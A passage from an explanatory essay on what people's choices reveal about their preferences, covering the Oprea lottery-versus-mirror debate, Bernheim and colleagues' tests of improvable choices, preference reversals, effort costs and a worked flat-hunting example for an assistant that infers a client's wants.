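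A fitted depth of 2 may not mean that the person looked two steps ahead. At every depth, the model adds an estimate of the value of everything beyond the last step, and if that estimate were perfect, the depth would make no difference on average. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by changing people's foresight directly, for instance with time pressure. Such a test could also check the assumption of a single reward function. If time pressure changes only how people plan, rewards fitted separately to hurried and unhurried episodes should be roughly the same.

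### People who are still learning what they like

A person's choices can also change because they are learning what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. In one of its models, the person applies the logit rule to their current estimate of each reward instead of the true value. The estimates improve quickly enough that the total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. For example, if the total error is 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, the average error falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

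The observer can then ignore the learning and treat the shares of past choices as if they came from someone who already knew their own tastes:

R(a) − R(b) = ln(share of a / share of b) / β

If someone has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and dramas 10%, and β is 1, the estimated reward for thrillers is 0.69 higher than for comedies and 1.79 higher than for dramas. The average error of these estimates shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows. The observer must know β, and must also know the sum of the rewards to recover their absolute level.

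An observer who assumes only that the person learns to choose well in the long run can identify the person's favourite option but can't tell how the others compare. If the observer guesses that the person's latest choice is the best option, those guesses do nearly as well over time as the person's own choices.

This kind of change is easier to handle than strategy switching because its effect fades. The film viewer's early experiments make up less and less of the record, while the flat hunter may stay hurried for as long as the observer watches. Applying the same formula to a mix of hurried and unhurried choices would keep giving a distorted answer, however many choices the observer collected. The formula gives the right answer if it is applied only to the unhurried choices, but the observer must have recorded which choices were hurried.

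## Which choices count as evidence of what a person wants

Suppose an observer knows that someone looking for a flat compared only rents when choosing flat B in a hurry, but weighed everything when choosing flat A on a quiet evening. The observer must still decide whether both choices are evidence of what the person wants. If the observer counts only the calm choice, A ranks above B, but if both count, they conflict in a way that more data on the person's strategies can't resolve.

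Economists have recently debated which choices show what a person wants, in most detail for gambles. They disagree about whether people depart from expected value because of their tastes or by mistake.

### Gambles without the risk

People tend to overvalue a small chance of winning money and undervalue a large one. They also tend to pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss and too little to avoid a likely one. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. Along with loss aversion, it is the main evidence for prospect theory, although the theory's parameters can also reflect the use of simple heuristics. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns appear even when choices involve no risk.

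Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, participants would receive the contents of one box chosen at random, which gives a 90% chance of $25. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. The two versions look the same and require the same information, but a mirror has a correct value, and anyone who values it differently can only lose money.

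In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. In each task they chose repeatedly between the boxes and an alternative that changed from row to row, and their valuation came from the point where they switched. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who departed further from expected value in the direction of these patterns in lotteries tended to do so in mirrors too (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that the patterns largely reflect the difficulty of valuing complicated things, and that economists should not treat them as tastes when judging what is good for people.

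### Confusion or complexity

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and blamed the similarity between lotteries and mirrors on a confusing experiment. According to Wu's (2025) summary of their case in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the similarity came largely from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors at expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

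On the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn gave further evidence that Oprea's participants were confused. About 21% of them gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among those who had made no mistakes on the questions, 12.4% still gave incoherent answers.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to train people, not to test them. The software corrected each wrong answer, and mistakes became much rarer from one question to the next. Oprea also reported means, where the critics had reported medians, and found that people who made no mistakes still misvalued mirrors in the usual direction on average.

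Both summaries can be accurate. Suppose 80% of people value a mirror correctly and 20% pick a number at random between $0 and $25. For the mirror of a 10% chance of $25, the median is the correct $2.50, but the mean is 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50. For the mirror of a 90% chance, the median is the correct $22.50, but the mean is $20.50. The mean is too high for the long shot and too low for the likely win, although nobody in the example has distorted any probability.

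Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2*, defended the medians by resampling the data 150 times, which left the median for most mirrors unchanged. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, objected that medians hide a strong asymmetry, since people err in the direction of prospect theory three times as often as in the other direction. But random answers would be lopsided too. If they were spread evenly between $0 and $25, 90% would be above $2.50 and 75% would be above $6.25, the value of the mirror of a 25% chance. A three-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence of anything more systematic than careless clicking. People who are careless with lotteries would also tend to be careless with mirrors, which could produce the correlation between the two.

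Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, responds that careless or approximate answers are what the mirrors were designed to detect. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't show how common such answers are in simpler experiments. A later test of the method suggests that they were very common in Oprea's. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of subjects put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10 boxes of $25. The other subjects valued mirrors much closer to expected value.

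The dispute is partly about the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for a ranking that should count when judging a person's welfare, while many economists use it for whatever a person's choices reveal. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky called some consequences of prospect theory "normatively unacceptable" and based the theory partly on how people perceive riskless things such as brightness. On Wakker's reading, finding the same patterns without risk supports prospect theory as a description of behaviour. An observer can then use the theory to correct a person's choices, for example by removing the distortion of probabilities and treating what remains as the person's taste.

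Both sides discard some answers as evidence of what the person wants. They disagree about how many to discard, and about whether the people who understood the task reveal a real taste for or against risk.

### Three tests that disagree

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of finding the choices to discard. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information as the person, fully knew the person's objectives and optimised perfectly would choose differently. The observer discards the improvable choices and takes the rest, called the welfare-relevant domain, to reveal the person's values.

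The main experiment had 999 participants, who each made 20 choices. In the basic risky choice, a person took either a sure amount or a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's expected value half the time and a dollar below it otherwise, so someone who cared only about expected value would take it in half of the choices. People took it about three quarters of the time. In the riskless version, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, so choosing the option that paid less was an error. The amount for one or both options was written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30.

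In the first method, the observer asks people what each option pays and how likely each payment is, and removes the choices of those who answer incorrectly. In the second, the observer removes choices in which people have little confidence, here below 50 on a scale of 100. In the third, Oprea's pattern matching, the observer treats a pattern in risky choices as an error if it also appears as an error in riskless ones.

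| Method | Result | What it implies about avoiding risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | Sure amount taken in 75% of choices with correct answers, 67% with incorrect ones | A genuine taste |
| Asking about confidence | Sure amount taken in 78% of more confident choices, 43% of less confident ones | A genuine taste, and taking risks is suspect |
| Pattern matching | Sure amount taken in 76% of risky choices, and its counterpart in 64% of riskless ones | An error |

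An observer who relied on confidence would discard many of the choices to gamble, while one who relied on pattern matching would distrust the choices to play safe, so they would draw opposite conclusions about the same people.

To find out why the methods disagreed, Bernheim and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in which they asked people to explain their lack of confidence. For half of the risky choices that people explained, a top-rated reason was that the option they had picked was risky. Reasons that implied they might have decided badly were top-rated for only 22%. Someone who knowingly takes a gamble can still feel unsure how it will turn out, so low confidence is a poor reason to discard the choice.

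Pattern matching depended heavily on people mistaking the riskless task for a gamble. When participants described the options before choosing, those who made this mistake took the counterpart of the sure amount 71% of the time, and the others took it 53% of the time. Bernheim and colleagues also ran a version close to Oprea's, with the same display for both kinds of task. In that version, reminding participants that the riskless task involved no risk lowered the rate at which they took this counterpart from 60% to 53%, but lowered the error rate only from 31% to 27%. Participants who got the reminder still made mistakes, but these no longer looked like a dislike of risk.

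This version is also relevant to one of Oprea's replies, that people who make errors on comprehension questions are inattentive and take shortcuts in every task. If so, people who make no such errors should avoid risk less in real gambles. But they took the sure amount slightly more often than the others, 81% of the time compared with 75%.

The evidence against pattern matching is therefore strong for these gambles, but it doesn't show that people's risky choices serve them well. The first method performed best, yet it missed about a quarter of the errors in riskless choices, where the observer could check. Bernheim and colleagues stress that passing a test means only that the test detected no error.

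They also consider it worse to discard a good choice than to keep a bad one, because governments may use evidence of mistakes to overrule people. An observer who wants to help someone find a flat faces different risks. An observer who discards the hurried choice of B loses a little information about rent, but one who treats it as a careful choice can become certain of the wrong weights.

An observer could apply all three methods to that choice by asking the flat hunter how large B is, asking how confident they feel, and having them choose in a hurry for a client whose weights the observer has set. If they took the cheapest flat for a client who cares mostly about size, that would be an error. But they might have forgotten the client and used their own tastes, much as Oprea's participants may have mistaken mirrors for lotteries.

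### Judging welfare with or without a model of the mind

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from choices without modelling how people think. They describe each choice by the available options and the conditions under which it is made, such as a deadline or the order of a list. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If the flat hunter takes A when calm and B when hurried, the rule ranks neither above the other. The observer can obtain a ranking by setting aside the hurried choices, but this requires evidence from outside the choices, such as a finding that people under pressure overlook information they have been shown.

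This approach is cautious and doesn't require deciding which of many models of the mind is right, but it often gives no answer. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti replied that an observer needs a model of the person's procedure to know what a choice reveals.

A model of how a person decides can help an observer rank options that Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, a person satisfices, with a lower standard on Fridays than on Mondays. The person takes c on Mondays and a on Fridays from the same list, so the rule leaves a and c unranked. An observer who knows the procedure can tell that c is better, because the person passes over a to reach c on Mondays.

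A model also lets the observer keep some choices that would otherwise be discarded, and draw weaker conclusions from them. If the person compared only the most important attribute when hurriedly choosing B, the choice shows that rent ranks first. But the model may be wrong, and the choices may never reveal the error. A helper can combine the two approaches. If A ranks above B under every plausible model, the helper doesn't need to know which model is correct, and if the rankings differ, the helper has a reason to ask the person.

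Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to both approaches in 2016. They argued that economists who correct people's mistakes imagine a perfectly rational chooser inside each person, whose consistent preferences would emerge if the errors went away. Psychology gives little reason to believe in such a chooser. A person in a cafeteria may take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. If this person knows everything relevant about both, reasons perfectly well, and simply wants whichever dessert is more prominent, neither choice contains a mistake for the observer to remove.

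This objection is strongest when only the presentation changes. The flat hunter's case is different if the person cares about size and location but ignored both when hurried, because the observer can then point to facts the person would have wanted to consider. But even without the hurry, the person may not have a single ranking. After comparing the flats carefully, they might still prefer whichever one they saw last, and an observer who insisted on a true ranking would have to invent one.

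When Bernheim and colleagues define an improvable choice, they assume that the person has objectives that the planner could know. They allow, though, that some preferences are "fuzzy", and don't count fuzziness as a sign that a choice could be improved.

### Preferences built during the choice

Payne, Bettman and Johnson drew the related conclusion from their work on strategies that people who construct a way of deciding as they go, partly in response to what they happen to see, may also construct their preferences as they go. On this view, the deadline, the layout of the website and the form of the question help to create a person's ranking of flats, so the observer isn't always recording a ranking that the person had already stored.

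The best-known evidence comes from asking people both to choose between two gambles and to price each one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Economists call this a preference reversal. It violates procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking.

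Suppose gamble P offers an 80% chance of $10 and gamble D offers a 20% chance of $40. Someone chooses P over D, but would sell P for no less than $7.75 and D for no less than $9.40. If these prices measure what each gamble is worth to the person, D is worth more. An observer would therefore infer a preference for P from the choice alone, but for D from the prices alone.

A person who shows a reversal may still have had a preference beforehand. They may value P at $7.50 and D at $6, but price each gamble by starting from its prize and moving only 90% of the way to its value. This gives 10 − 0.9 × 2.50 = $7.75 for P and 40 − 0.9 × 34 = $9.40 for D. In this case the person preferred P all along, and the prices are misleading because D's larger prize raised its price more. Alternatively, the person may have had no view of what either gamble was worth, and formed two different rankings by paying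 attention to the chances when choosing and to the dollars when pricing.

The observer can test the first explanation by offering a choice between D and a sure $8. Someone who values D at $6 will take the $8, despite having asked for at least $9.40. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a test of this kind in 1990 and attributed most reversals to people overpricing the long shot. That favours trusting choices over prices for these gambles, although the test depends on assuming that the choice is right when the two conflict.

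Oprea's experiments add evidence that the method of asking matters. Asking for valuations directly instead of using lists of choices changed the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. The method had nearly the same effect on lotteries and mirrors. Since a mirror has only one correct value, at least some of this effect is error rather than a newly formed taste.

A person can also have some preferences before choosing and form others while choosing. The flat hunter probably knows before searching that a lower rent is better, other things being equal, but may have no idea how much rent an extra room is worth until they have to choose between two particular flats. The observer can then expect stable answers about which attributes matter, but less stable ones about their exact weights. A range of weights would describe such a person better than a single estimate, however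 many choices the observer had seen.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply this doubt to AI systems. They argue that people build preferences from their reasons and values, that these values sometimes have no common scale, and that a person's preferences change with time and context. On this view, a reward function learned from choices is a poor target for a general assistant because it treats preferences as fixed when the person is still working them out. They would instead have an AI system follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They still accept learning rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

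Finding a flat may be such a task, at least for rent and size. Still, a good housing assistant would surely try to find out what the client cares about, which seems to require some inference about wants. The proposal changes how the assistant uses what it infers. An assistant that had to maximise a learned reward would pick a flat even if the client's choices conflicted, while one that followed a standard of good assistance could show the client the conflict and leave it unresolved.

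### Saving effort or making a mistake

Even a person with stable wants may use a shortcut because careful comparison isn't worth the trouble. Using the shortcut is not a mistake if it is the best the person can do given the effort of thinking. But someone who finds the comparison easier, or who can make it once for many people, could still choose better for that person. This is partly why Bernheim and colleagues use the word "improvable". Oprea likewise allows that what the paper calls mistakes may be optimal after accounting for the effort of processing information.

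Participants in Oprea's main experiment could gain very little from careful thought. They had a 20% chance of being paid for one row of one list, out of 28 lists. Suppose a list has 25 rows with sure amounts rising by a dollar, and someone values a mirror worth $2.50 at $6.50. That person wrongly turns down $3, $4, $5 and $6, losing $8 over those four rows. The expected loss is 8/25 × 0.2/28, or about a fifth of a cent. Skipping the arithmetic was therefore reasonable, but the answer is still not evidence of the person's tastes.

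Oprea found that simplifying the arithmetic by using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, and suspects that people were avoiding the effort of working out how to approach the problem. In another version, which used students and paid five times as much, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors. The larger payments may have led people to think harder, but the students may also have found the task easier.

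Why the flat hunter took the shortcut affects what a helper should do. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, flat A is worth 1.2 points more than B. The table uses the same points for the effort of weighing everything. The third row describes someone with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, who took B because rent matters far more to them.

| Why the person took B | Effort of weighing everything | Net effect of making the person do it | Flat a helper should pick |
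|---|---|---|---|
| It saved more effort than A was worth | 2.0 | −0.8 | A |
| The person overestimated the effort | 0.5 | +0.7 | A |
| The person cares mostly about rent | 0.5 | −0.5 | B |

A helper that can compare flats without any effort from the person should pick A in both of the first two cases. The person wanted to save effort in deciding, and the helper satisfies that wish by doing the comparison. If the helper copied the person's choice instead, the person would end up with a worse flat even though they no longer needed to save effort. Reading the choice as a strong preference for low rent would lead to the same result.

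The difference between the first two cases matters when the person will keep choosing alone. A compulsory waiting period, or a message urging the person to compare every feature, would help someone who had misjudged the effort but harm someone who had judged it correctly. A ready-made comparison that takes almost no effort to read would help both.

Asking whether the person regrets taking B doesn't separate these two cases. A person who sensibly saved effort will also wish they had chosen A once somebody else has done the comparison. A better question is whether they would use the same shortcut next time, knowing how much it tends to lose and how long the full comparison takes. For the same reason, when people revise a choice after an experimenter points out that it conflicts with their own principles, the revision shows that the choice could be improved, but not that making it quickly was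 a mistake.

People may also choose an option because it will take less effort after the decision is made. For example, someone may pick a flat with a single all-inclusive bill to avoid dealing with five suppliers every month. A helper that compares flats for them doesn't remove that burden, so it should count avoiding the burden as part of what the person wants, unless it will also handle the bills. Other people enjoy looking for a flat or want to make the decision themselves, and a helper that decides alone deprives them of that.

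Nor is a helper completely free of costs if it doesn't know the person's weights, because its questions take effort to answer. In the earlier example with two candidate sets of weights, the hurried choice of B left a probability of 0.56 that the weights were rent-heavy. Picking A gains 1.2 points if the weights are balanced and loses 0.7 if they are rent-heavy:

0.44 × 1.2 − 0.56 × 0.7 ≈ 0.14

The helper should therefore pick A, although the person took B and probably has the weights that favour B. This assumes that a point is worth the same under both sets of weights, which the choices alone can't establish. Always picking A gives the person an average of 0.56 × 0.7, or about 0.39, fewer points than choosing with the weights known. Asking a question that would reveal the weights is worthwhile only if answering it lowers the person's utility by less than that.
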